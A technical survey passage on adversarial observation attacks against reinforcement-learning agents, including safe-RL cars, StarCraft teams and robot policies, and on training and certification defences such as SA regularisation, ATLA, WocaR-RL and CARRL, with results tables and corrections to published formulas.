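Suppose a car earns reward for speed and incurs a safety cost whenever it exceeds 1.5 metres per second, so it has learned to drive at 1.4. If the attacker makes its speed reading 0.2 too low, the car accelerates to a true speed of 1.6. It now earns more reward and breaks the limit at every step. Min Q would make the car slow down, which reduces its reward but makes it safer.

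An optimal safe policy has the highest reward of any policy that respects the safety limit, so a policy with a higher reward must break the limit. Liu and colleagues call these higher-reward policies tempting. An attack that raises an optimal victim's expected reward must therefore make the victim unsafe. But real victims are rarely optimal, so an attack may raise their reward only by correcting some of their mistakes.

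An optimal victim also has no safety margin if it may mix policies. For example, if the cost limit κ is 25, an agent could follow a tempting policy with an expected cost of 60 in 30% of episodes and a policy with an expected cost of 10 in the rest. Its expected cost would be exactly 25, and it would earn more reward than by always following the lower-cost policy, so that policy alone is not optimal. The optimal policy's expected cost therefore equals κ, and any attack that raises it breaks the limit.

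Liu and colleagues also prove that a single false observation can add at most

2Lε [ p_s C + γC / (1 − γ) ]

to the expected cost. L measures how quickly the victim's action distribution changes with the observation, C is the largest possible cost of one step, and p_s is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state next. They conclude that a safe agent should keep its distance from unsafe states, which lowers p_s. But with γ = 0.99 the second term is 99C, while the first is at most C, so the bound itself hardly depends on that distance.

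Anyone who reimplements the two attackers should check the sign of the update. The published pseudocode subtracts the gradient of Q, which would minimise both values.

### Costs and rewards in the experiments

The tests used a simulated car, drone and four-legged ant. In the Run tasks, the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs costs for crossing them or speeding. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for circling, but the safe region is narrower than the circle. The victims were PPO agents trained to limit their costs. Each cell below gives the average reward, then the average cost, over 50 episodes for each of five training runs. Adaptive MAD is a version of MAD that attacks only when the victim's expected future cost is above a threshold.

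| Task | No attack | Adaptive MAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 559 / 3.7 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0 | 345 / 1.8 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 702 / 2.5 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 407 / 22 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 635 / 29 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 185 / 5.3 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

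On three tasks, the maximum-reward attack caused higher safety costs than the attack that targets cost directly. The two tied on Car-Run and Drone-Run, where costs barely varied between episodes, so both had probably reached a ceiling. The maximum-reward attack may have been stronger on the other three because a safe agent seldom incurs costs, which leaves its cost critic few examples to learn from, while its reward critic can learn from every step.

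Ordinary MAD lowered rewards but was poor at raising costs. On Car-Circle it was less effective at raising them than random noise. Liu and colleagues suggest that a poorly performing agent may stay away from the risky regions.

The maximum-reward attack is supposed to be stealthy, meaning that it does not lower the victim's reward. It was stealthy on four tasks, but the reward fell by 34% on Car-Circle and by 83% on Drone-Circle. The attack could not lower the expected discounted reward if its Q values and search were exact, by the same policy-improvement argument that applies to Min Q. Errors in the critic or the search therefore probably caused the two drops.

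Adaptive MAD caused the highest cost on Drone-Circle and left most of the reward intact. The other two attacks may look weaker there because they ended episodes early, which left less time for costs to accumulate. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* found this effect on the same task with a different attack. As that attack's budget grew from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264. However, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, and the total cost fell at the larger budgets.

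The definition of stealth also sets no limit on increases in reward. On Car-Run the reward rose by 11%, and the unattacked reward had a standard deviation of only about 1, so a monitor that checked for unusually high rewards would detect the attack immediately. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a two-sided definition would be stricter, but argue that operators usually set only a lower bound on performance.

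### Choosing which members of a team to deceive

In a team, the worst action for one agent can depend on what the others do. Suppose two robots normally lift a beam together and earn a reward of 10. If one lifts and the other waits, the beam tips and the team loses 20. If both wait, the team earns 0. An attacker who considers each robot separately, assuming the other lifts, would make both wait, which does less harm than making only one wait. To find the worst combination, the attacker needs a joint action value, which depends on every agent's action.

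Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduce an attack called RTCA that learns such a value with Sarsa. The attacker first records the team playing with occasional random actions, so that the record includes mistakes as well as good play. A network then learns Q(s, a₁, …, a_N) for the N agents from this record. At each time step of the attack, RTCA does the following:

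1. It searches for the M agents, and the actions for them, that give the lowest joint value while the other agents act normally.
2. It changes each chosen agent's observation by one sign-gradient step, towards the target action and away from the normal one.
3. The chosen agents act on their false observations and the rest on their true ones.

For the first step, Zhou and Liu use differential evolution, a search method that needs the network's outputs but not its gradients. The search starts with 400 random candidates, each listing M agents and M actions. To make a new candidate, it adds half the difference between two candidates to a third and mixes the result with an existing one. The new candidate replaces the existing one if it has a lower joint value.

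The smallest cases do not need an evolutionary search. On a StarCraft map with eight marines on each side, an agent has at most 14 actions: four moves, eight attacks, stopping and doing nothing. With M = 1 there are at most 8 × 14 = 112 options, so the attacker could check them all with fewer evaluations than the first 400 candidates take. The search becomes more useful as M grows. It also does not check whether the budget is large enough to trigger the target actions, so RTCA, like Min Q, can target actions that the attack cannot trigger.

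Two of the published formulas need correcting before use. The Sarsa loss sums the temporal-difference errors without squaring them, and the observation update adds the gradient of its loss when it should subtract it to reduce the loss.

### Results on StarCraft teams

Zhou and Liu attacked teams trained with VDN and QMIX. Both algorithms give each agent its own Q network and combine the outputs into a joint value during training. VDN adds the outputs, while QMIX combines them with a network, which is more flexible. The table gives the percentage of games won when the attacker deceives one agent at a time, changing each coordinate of its observation by at most 0.1.

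| Units and training algorithm | No attack | Best-action | Learned adversary | PA-AD | RTCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Marines, QMIX | 97 | 90 | 97 | 77 | 84 |
| 8 Marines, VDN | 100 | 68 | 97 | 87 | 68 |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots, QMIX | 97 | 65 | 97 | 87 | 52 |
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots, VDN | 90 | 45 | 94 | 48 | 52 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots, QMIX | 90 | 65 | 84 | 65 | 32 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots, VDN | 84 | 42 | 77 | 52 | 6 |
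| 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots, QMIX | 90 | 61 | 94 | 48 | 35 |

RTCA succeeded most clearly against the team of three Stalkers and five Zealots. Another attack did as well or better in only three cases, and the gaps were at most 7 percentage points, which chance could explain over 32 games. With two deceived agents, RTCA was best or tied for best in six of seven comparisons, and teams won at most 29% of their games.

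The comparison favours RTCA, because the other attacks deceived agents picked at random at each step. The learned adversary and PA-AD were also trained with the whole team under attack, which is a different task from deceiving one member. The results don't separate the benefit of picking the right agent from the benefit of picking the right action. An attack that gave randomly picked agents their worst actions would help separate the two.

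Zhou and Liu tested where the joint value should come from. When RTCA used the VDN team's own joint value, the team of two Stalkers and three Zealots won 87% of its games, compared with 52% when RTCA used the Sarsa value. VDN adds individual values, and the beam example shows how this can mislead an attacker. A sum that gives 10 when both robots lift and −20 when one waits must give −50 when both wait, so the attacker would choose to make both wait, which is harmless. Against QMIX teams, attacks using the team's own value and the Sarsa value did similar damage.

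A value learned from one team can also be used to attack another. On the marine map, attacks using the Sarsa value learned from the QMIX team cut the VDN team's win rate to 29%, while attacks using the value learned from the VDN team itself left it at 68%. An evaluator should therefore try several joint values, just as they would try several Robust Sarsa critics.

### From the worst observation to a range of bad ones

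Min Q looks for the single worst observation in a fixed set. Real sensor errors are rarely that unlucky at every step, and they may have no sharp limit. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, start instead from an expected noise distribution p(ŝ | s), such as a Gaussian around the true state. Their soft worst-case attack picks a distribution ν that minimises

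E[ Q(s, π(ŝ)) ] + α KL(ν ‖ p), with ŝ drawn from ν.

The first term favours harmful observations, and the second penalises the attacker for departing from the expected noise. The solution is

ν(ŝ | s) ∝ p(ŝ | s) exp( −Q(s, π(ŝ)) / α ).

In practice, the attacker draws 64 observations from p and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(−Q/α). A lower temperature α favours low values more strongly. Suppose there are only three observations, leading to actions worth 10, 9 and 4. The attacker shows the worst one 99% of the time at α = 1 and 66% of the time at α = 4. At α = 2048 the choice is almost uniform, so the attack is close to ordinary noise. As α approaches 0, the attacker always shows the worst of the 64 samples, though a gradient search might find something worse.

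The temperature α has the same units as Q. If a developer multiplies every reward by 10, α must grow tenfold to keep the attack the same, so comparing values of α across tasks can be misleading.

Nakanishi and colleagues tested the attack on four simulated robots controlled by soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a stochastic actor and Q critics. Rewards fell as α approached 0, and ordinary SAC agents lost the most. The researchers also proposed a simpler mixture. With probability κ_worst, it shows the agent the worst observation that a critic-guided gradient search can find, and otherwise it shows a random observation within the budget. In these tests, both attacks used normal Q values, so they were as short-sighted as Min Q.

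### Physical robots and large robot policies

Most published evidence on attacks guided by a learned value comes from simulators. *CIVA*, a recent example, targets DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its surroundings from images. Like the V-based attack on PPO agents, it lowers the value the critic assigns to the false image. It cut the reward on a simulated walking task by 26%, compared with 2% for MAD. When the agent's prediction of immediate reward guided the attack instead of the critic, the reward fell by 5%.

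On Pong, CIVA lowered the score from 21 to 3. This is 43% of the possible range, because Pong scores go down to −21, though the paper reports it as an 86% drop. The attack could also change each pixel by up to 24 brightness levels, whereas Zhang and colleagues needed only one to defeat a DQN agent. All these averages come from five episodes.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* includes one of the few tests on a physical robot. A PPO policy trained to respect a speed limit drove a small wheeled robot around an indoor track. The attackers changed the encoded camera image and the speed readings inside the robot's software, so the attack did not have to work through the camera. The victim had no Q critic for cost, so the value-guided attack maximised the victim's state-value estimate of cost.

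That attack drove the robot off the track in 3 of 10 runs, compared with none of the 20 runs without an attack. The paper's own attack, which uses a safety score learned from demonstrations and no value function, succeeded in 17 of 19 runs, and MAD with access to the real policy succeeded in all five. The cost critic's output barely changed within the perturbation budget, and following its gradient mainly slowed the robot down. This resembles the caution that may have protected some simulated PPO agents from V-based attacks. A maximum-cost attack with a Q critic might work better.

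In an earlier physical test, Pan and colleagues used the victim's Q values to choose a target action. The victim was a toy robot with a DQN policy that could go forward, turn left or turn right. They printed an image patch designed to trigger the robot's worst action and tested it from 50 viewing angles. With the patch directly in front, the attack succeeded 55% of the time with access to the network and 50% with queries alone. Success fell to between 29% and 48% when they moved the patch off-centre. The results don't include an ordinary patch for comparison, so it is unclear how much the attack's success depended on the printed pattern.

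Vision-language-action models are large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Attacks on them and related models usually have other objectives or change other inputs:

- *BadWAM* (2026) changes the observation to shift the predicted actions as far as possible, which is close to MAD. Its tests use two robot-manipulation benchmarks.
- *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) perturbs visual features using gradients and attention, entirely in simulation.
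- *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) changes the wording of the instruction.

The closest physical test is in *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026), which uses SAC to train an adversary directly on a robot controlled by the vision-language-action model π0.5. SAC learns action values, so a learned value guides this adversary. But the adversary adds a bounded disturbance to the robot's movements, four steps at a time, and does not change its observations.

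*Guided Action Flow* (2026) trains a small action-value critic on recorded attempts at a task and uses its gradient to improve the actions of a frozen vision-language-action model. On a physical robot, this raised the success rate across six tasks from 60.0% to 82.5%. An attacker could try to use such a critic's gradient to lower the value of the actions instead, passing it back through the policy to alter the camera image. No one appears to have published a test of this attack.

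## Can agents be trained to withstand these attacks?

Training can help an agent keep far more of its reward under Robust Sarsa and stronger attacks. Training on attacks guided by the agent's own critic has worked poorly. Smoothing the policy, training against a learned adversary and estimating the worst case directly have worked better. But several agents that withstood Robust Sarsa later failed under other attacks, and some training methods greatly reduce the reward an agent earns when it isn't under attack.

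### Training on critic-guided attacks

Pattanaik and colleagues first trained an agent normally, then kept training it while their gradient attack falsified its observations. They compared it with ordinary agents trained for the same number of steps.

The tests changed the physics, not the observations, so they don't measure resistance to observation attacks. In cart-pole, the researchers varied the cart's mass and the pole's length, and the retrained agents earned more reward than the ordinary ones across a wide range of both. In mountain car, the retrained agents did better mostly when the engine was barely strong enough to climb the hill. False observations during training may push an agent into awkward states and teach it to recover, which would also help with a heavier cart.

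Zhang and colleagues tested in 2020 whether training agents under attack makes them more robust, and the results were poor. They trained PPO agents with the V-based critic attack running in half of the training steps. Reward without an attack fell from 3168 to 174 on Hopper, from 4620 to −11 on Walker2d and from 5271 to 234 on Humanoid. DDPG agents trained under attack at every step did a little better when they were not attacked. But on four of the five tasks, they earned less reward than ordinary agents under the strongest attack.

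In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained a version that worked normally when unattacked. These are its rewards on Hopper:

| Hopper agent | No attack | V-based critic attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3167 | 1464 | 794 | 636 |
| PPO trained on the V-based attack | 2755 | 2681 | 1219 | 291 |

Training an agent against one attack almost eliminated the damage from that attack and somewhat reduced the damage from Robust Sarsa, but the learned adversary did more damage than it had before the training. On HalfCheetah, an agent trained the same way scored 5440 under the V-based attack, slightly above the 5241 it scored without an attack, but random noise cut its reward to 2910.

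An agent can learn to compensate for a predictable attacker. If an attacker always adds 0.1 to a speed reading, the agent can learn to subtract 0.1 and act on the correct speed. If a new attacker subtracts 0.1 instead, the agent's estimate is 0.2 too low, twice the error of an agent never trained under attack. The experiments don't show whether agents learned such a correction on Hopper, but it would produce the same pattern.

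### Keeping the actions steady

The theorem behind the MAD attack also suggests a defence. In full, the limit that Zhang and colleagues proved on the loss of value is

2 [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] · R_max · D.

R_max is the largest absolute reward, and D is the largest total variation distance an attacker can create between the agent's normal and attacked action distributions. Roughly, one factor of 1/(1 − γ) accounts for the number of steps at which the attacker can interfere, and the other for the future reward that each wrong action puts at risk.

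The state-adversarial (SA) regulariser is a training penalty that aims to keep D small. For a PPO agent with mean action μ and covariance matrix Σ, the penalty for each visited state is

(κ/2) · max over ŝ ∈ B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)),

where κ sets its strength. This is the quantity that MAD maximises. The training algorithm estimates the maximum with convex relaxation or a noisy gradient search. For DDPG agents, the penalty uses the distance between π(s) and π(ŝ). For DQN agents, it grows when a permitted observation brings another action's Q value close to, or above, that of the preferred action.

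The theorem itself guarantees very little. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it rules out a one-motor robot losing all its reward only if the attack shifts the mean action by less than about 1.3% of the action's standard deviation.

The regulariser still worked well in the experiments. In 2020, SA-PPO raised the lowest reward under attack from 733 to as much as 1403 on Hopper, and from 884 to 6074 on Humanoid. Natural reward also rose. The trade-off was worse on HalfCheetah in the 2021 study, where the lowest reward under attack rose from −660 to 3028 but natural reward fell from 7117 to 3632.

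Stronger smoothing eventually stops helping. At κ = 1, an SA-PPO agent on Hopper had a natural reward of only 1436, and no setting of κ matched the reward under attack of an agent trained against a learned adversary. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* illustrates the problem with an example in which an agent has two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Steady actions don't protect an agent on that route, because even a slight deviation is fatal.

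The SA penalty also makes no distinction between a harmless change of action and a disastrous one. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, address this with a method called RADIAL. If a DQN agent takes action a, each lower-valued action y adds a penalty of

[Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)] · max(0, Q_high(y) − Q_low(a) + η).

Q_high and Q_low are bounds on the network's outputs over all permitted observations, and the margin η is half of the first bracket. Suppose the walking robot's Q values are 10 for a full stride, 9.9 for a short stride and 1 for a lunge, and an attacker may be able to shift each output by 3. The short stride adds a penalty of about 0.6 and the lunge adds 13.5, so training concentrates on preventing the lunge.

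For PPO agents, RADIAL replaces the action probabilities in the training loss with pessimistic bounds. It uses the lowest possible probability for actions that did better than expected and the highest for actions that did worse.

### Training against a learned adversary

The 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). Each round first trains the agent on false observations from a frozen adversary, then freezes the agent and trains the adversary to minimise the agent's reward. Because the adversary keeps changing, the agent can't rely on cancelling one fixed pattern of errors.

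Memory should help such an agent. If a robot moves at most 0.1 metres per step and its last reading was 1.0 metres, a new reading of 1.3 metres can't be entirely right. In the grid world where false observations repeatedly drove the agent into a trap, a planning program found a policy with eight memory states that earned close to the full reward. That test kept the adversary fixed, and an adversary trained against the new policy might have done more harm.

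The table gives each agent's natural reward, then its lowest reward under six kinds of attack. "MLP" is an ordinary network without memory.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3167 / 636 | 4472 / 1086 | 7117 / −660 | 5687 / −872 |
| PPO on V-based attack | 2755 / 291 | 4058 / 733 | 5241 / 447 | 3469 / −672 |
| SA-PPO | 3705 / 1076 | 4487 / 2908 | 3632 / 3028 | 4292 / 2511 |
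| ATLA, MLP | 2559 / 976 | 3138 / 2213 | 5417 / 2170 | 4894 / 33 |
| ATLA, LSTM | 3487 / 1224 | 3920 / 3219 | 5766 / 2485 | 5612 / 716 |
| ATLA, LSTM and SA | 3291 / 1772 | 3842 / 3239 | 6157 / 4806 | 5359 / 3765 |

Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA with an MLP outperformed SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but in their results it earned lower rewards under attack on both. ATLA did best when they combined it with an LSTM (for memory) and the SA regulariser. On Ant, adding the regulariser raised the lowest reward under attack from 716 to 3765. They didn't test an LSTM agent trained with the regulariser but without an adversary, so it is unclear how much the alternating training contributed to that result.

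Longer training doesn't always make the agent more robust. The combined agent for Hopper kept a reward of 3181 under Robust Sarsa when it was 80% through training, but only 2244 at the end.

ATLA also needs more experience because the adversary has to learn too. On Hopper, it used 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

WocaR-RL, the method that *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* introduces, avoids training an adversary. It learns a second critic, Q_w, which estimates the return if the agent takes action a in state s and the strongest attacker interferes from the next step on:

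Q_w(s, a) = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ min over a′ ∈ A(s′) of Q_w(s′, a′) ].

A(s′) is the set of actions that an attacker could trigger in s′ with a permitted observation. In the earlier game with a trap, Q_w(S, c) is −100, while the ordinary Q value is 8. If training makes the policy steady enough that no permitted observation in T triggers the −100 action, Q_w(S, c) rises to 8.

Finding A(s′) exactly is hard, so WocaR-RL computes bounds on the policy network's outputs and includes every action within them. This can add actions that no attacker could trigger. Suppose an attacker can raise one motor's torque by 0.1 only by lowering another's by 0.1. The bounds treat the motors separately, so they also allow both torques to rise. With exact calculations, the resulting Q_w could be too low but never too high, but WocaR-RL estimates Q_w with a trained critic, so the estimate could be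 too high as well.

WocaR-RL uses Q_w to steer the policy towards actions that remain valuable under attack. It also applies the SA regulariser with a different weight for each state,

w(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a),

so that smoothing concentrates on states where a wrong action costs most. In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle. PPO has no ordinary Q network, so the PPO version uses V(s) − minₐ Q_w(s, a) instead.

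Anyone who reimplements the DQN version should check how the training target mixes the two critics, because the published formula probably has the weights the wrong way round. It gives the ordinary value a weight of κ and the worst-case value 1 − κ. The schedule starts at κ = 0, which is supposed to mean ordinary training, but the formula then puts all the weight on the worst-case value.

The next table compares PPO agents from six training methods. Each cell gives the natural reward, the reward under Robust Sarsa and the lowest reward under any of five attacks, including PA-AD, the learned attack in which a director picks target actions. The ATLA agent has memory and the SA regulariser. PA-ATLA alternates between training the agent and training a PA-AD adversary.

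| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3167 / 794 / 160 | 4472 / 1336 / 804 | 7117 / 489 / −660 | 5687 / 268 / −2580 |
| SA-PPO | 3705 / 1130 / 856 | 4487 / 3808 / 1042 | 3632 / 3283 / 2512 | 4292 / 3412 / −1296 |
| ATLA | 3291 / 2244 / 1232 | 3842 / 3239 / 1224 | 6157 / 4806 / 2576 | 5359 / 4136 / 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 3449 / 3002 / 1529 | 4178 / 3966 / 2248 | 6289 / 5226 / 3840 | 5469 / 4124 / 2986 |
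| RADIAL | 3740 / 2141 / 1439 | 5251 / 3572 / 1395 | 4724 / 3864 / 2674 | 5076 / 3731 / 1544 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3616 / 3277 / 2390 | 4156 / 4093 / 2722 | 6032 / 5319 / 4269 | 5596 / 4339 / 3164 |

WocaR-PPO has the highest worst-case reward on all four robots, and its natural reward is never more than about 15% below that of ordinary PPO. It trains in 2.3 hours on Hopper, compared with 5.6 for ATLA. The comparison comes from the paper that proposes WocaR-PPO, and an outside team might find stronger attacks on it. On Walker2d, the WocaR-PPO agent learned to lower its body, a sensible way to avoid falling, while the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg.

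### Picking the safest action at test time

Lütjens and colleagues leave the trained DQN agent as it is and change how it picks actions. Their method, Certified Adversarially-Robust Reinforcement Learning (CARRL), assumes that the true state may lie anywhere within the error limits around the observation. It picks the action with the best worst-case value:

a* = argmaxₐ min over s ∈ B(ŝ) of Q(s, a).

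Suppose the walking robot estimates from its reading that a full stride has a value of 10 and a short one 9. If a slightly different true position would lower the full stride's value to 1 and the short stride's to 8.5, CARRL takes the short stride.

CARRL replaces the exact minimum with a lower bound, which it computes by passing linear bounds through the network. For a linear Q function such as 5 + 2s₁ − 3s₂, if s₁ can be wrong by 0.1 and s₂ by 0.2, the worst case is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.8 below the value at the observation. Each sensor can have its own error limit, which matters when one measures position and another measures speed.

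In the pedestrian simulation, CARRL reduced collisions under attack and lost little reward without an attack. But when the assumed error limit went above about 0.1, the robot tended to move away from the pedestrian and never reach its goal. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the larger limits included states far from the training data, where the Q values were wrong. Even with perfect Q values, an agent might freeze if every action could lead to a collision.

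On cart-pole, random noise of up to 0.25 lowered the ordinary agent's reward from 199 to 141. CARRL raised it to 180 with an assumed noise limit of only 0.05, so its formal bound didn't cover most of that noise.

The attack in the pedestrian tests pushed the agent towards the worst action under the ordinary DQN rule. An attacker who knew about CARRL would instead look for an observation that makes CARRL choose an action that is bad in the true state. CARRL also relies on ordinary Q values, so it is as short-sighted as Min Q and can pick an action that leads to a trap.

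### Does robustness have to cost reward?

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that there may be no policy that is best in every state under attack. In their toy problem with three states, a policy that always takes action 1 is worth 0 in the first state and 100 in the others, while one that chooses by coin flip is worth 50 in every state.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* considers a milder setting, in which the true state and any false observation the attacker may substitute for it have the same best action. One policy can then be the best both with and without an attacker, but in practice training rarely finds it. Compared with ordinary training, training against the strongest adversary lowered reward without an attacker by 32% on Hopper and 72% on HalfCheetah. It raised worst-case reward on all four robots tested, with the largest gain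 on Ant, from −3107 to 1648.

The paper's explanation is that a strong adversary creates many more policies at which training can get stuck because no small change improves them. These policies tend to be robust but earn low rewards. WocaR-PPO's results on Ant suggest that such a large loss is avoidable. Its worst-case reward of 3164 is well above the 1709 that the adversarially trained agent earned without any attack.

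One remedy is to weaken the adversary during training. The same paper proposes BARPO, which adjusts the adversary's strength and mixes in ordinary training, and reports that it consistently beats training against the strongest adversary. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly limits the attack during training so that the agent can still earn a good share of the reward.

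### What survival under an attack proves

An agent may survive a critic-guided attack because its policy is robust or because the critic was a poor guide for the attack. The agent's reward under that one attack isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

On Hopper, the ATLA agent with an MLP would look twice as robust as the SA-PPO agent if both were tested only with Robust Sarsa, but they were about equally weak against the learned adversary. The most damaging of 30 Robust Sarsa critics left the ATLA agent with a reward of 2329, statistically indistinguishable from its natural reward of 2559, while the learned adversary lowered it to 976. The SA-PPO agent kept 1130 under Robust Sarsa and 1076 under the learned adversary.

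On Ant, the ATLA agent with memory and the SA regulariser earned a reward of 4136 under the Robust Sarsa attack, and the PA-ATLA agent earned 4124. Under the PA-AD attack, the ATLA agent earned 220 and the PA-ATLA agent earned 2986.

Training against a strong adversary can still leave an agent vulnerable to a different one. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA agent, which was trained against PA-AD, scored 2521 under PA-AD but only 1529 under the plain learned adversary, which is normally the weaker attack.

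The same problem affects gradient attacks on Atari agents. With a budget of three brightness levels, a RADIAL agent on RoadRunner scored 38,576 under ten steps of untargeted PGD and 1,290 under PA-AD.

### Certificates and the greedy worst case

A certificate doesn't depend on finding a good attack. If bounds on a DQN agent's outputs show that its preferred action stays on top for every permitted observation, then no attack can change that action. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of actions they could certify in this way over 50 episodes, with a budget of one brightness level:

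| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN trained with convex relaxation | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.5% |
| SA-DQN trained with PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On Pong, both agents kept a perfect score of 21 under PGD attack. Every action the first agent took was certified, so no attack within the budget could have changed those games. The PGD-trained agent has no such guarantee, but it may be equally robust, since bounds can be too loose to certify a safe action.

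A certification rate below 100% is hard to translate into reward. The 98.4% rate on BankHeist doesn't guarantee 98.4% of the score, because one altered action can lead to states where the agent's actions aren't certified.

A certificate also applies only to the exact network tested. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* reports that PA-AD lowered an SA-DQN agent's Freeway score from 30.0 to 20.1 with the same budget of one brightness level. That should be impossible for an agent whose actions are all certified, so the later tests probably used a different agent or perturbations that exceeded the budget.

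Oikarinen and colleagues use the same kind of bounds to estimate a reward. Their greedy worst-case reward takes one episode to compute:

1. At each step, bound the network's output for every action over all permitted observations.
2. List the actions whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. An attacker might be able to trigger any of these.
3. Make the agent take the listed action with the lowest Q value in the true state, and add up the rewards.

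This is the Min Q attack with bounds in place of the search for an observation, so a poor gradient can't make it fail. But loose bounds may include actions that no attacker could trigger, which makes the estimate too low. The method is also as short-sighted as Min Q, which can make the estimate too high. For the game with the trap, the estimate would be 6 instead of −100.

The absolute worst-case reward, also from Oikarinen and colleagues, avoids this by trying every sequence of listed actions. If the game and the policy are deterministic, the result is never higher than the true worst case. But with two listed actions at each of 100 steps, there are about 10³⁰ sequences. Oikarinen and colleagues found that the greedy figure was often close to the absolute one where they could compute both.

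Both measures need a short list of actions, so they don't apply to robots with continuous motor commands. Convex relaxation can still bound how much an attack changes a robot's action, and these bounds were a few times smaller for SA-DDPG agents than for the other DDPG agents. Guaranteeing a minimum reward from these bounds would require bounding how the robot moves after every possible sequence of altered actions, which Zhang and colleagues consider impossible for most tasks.
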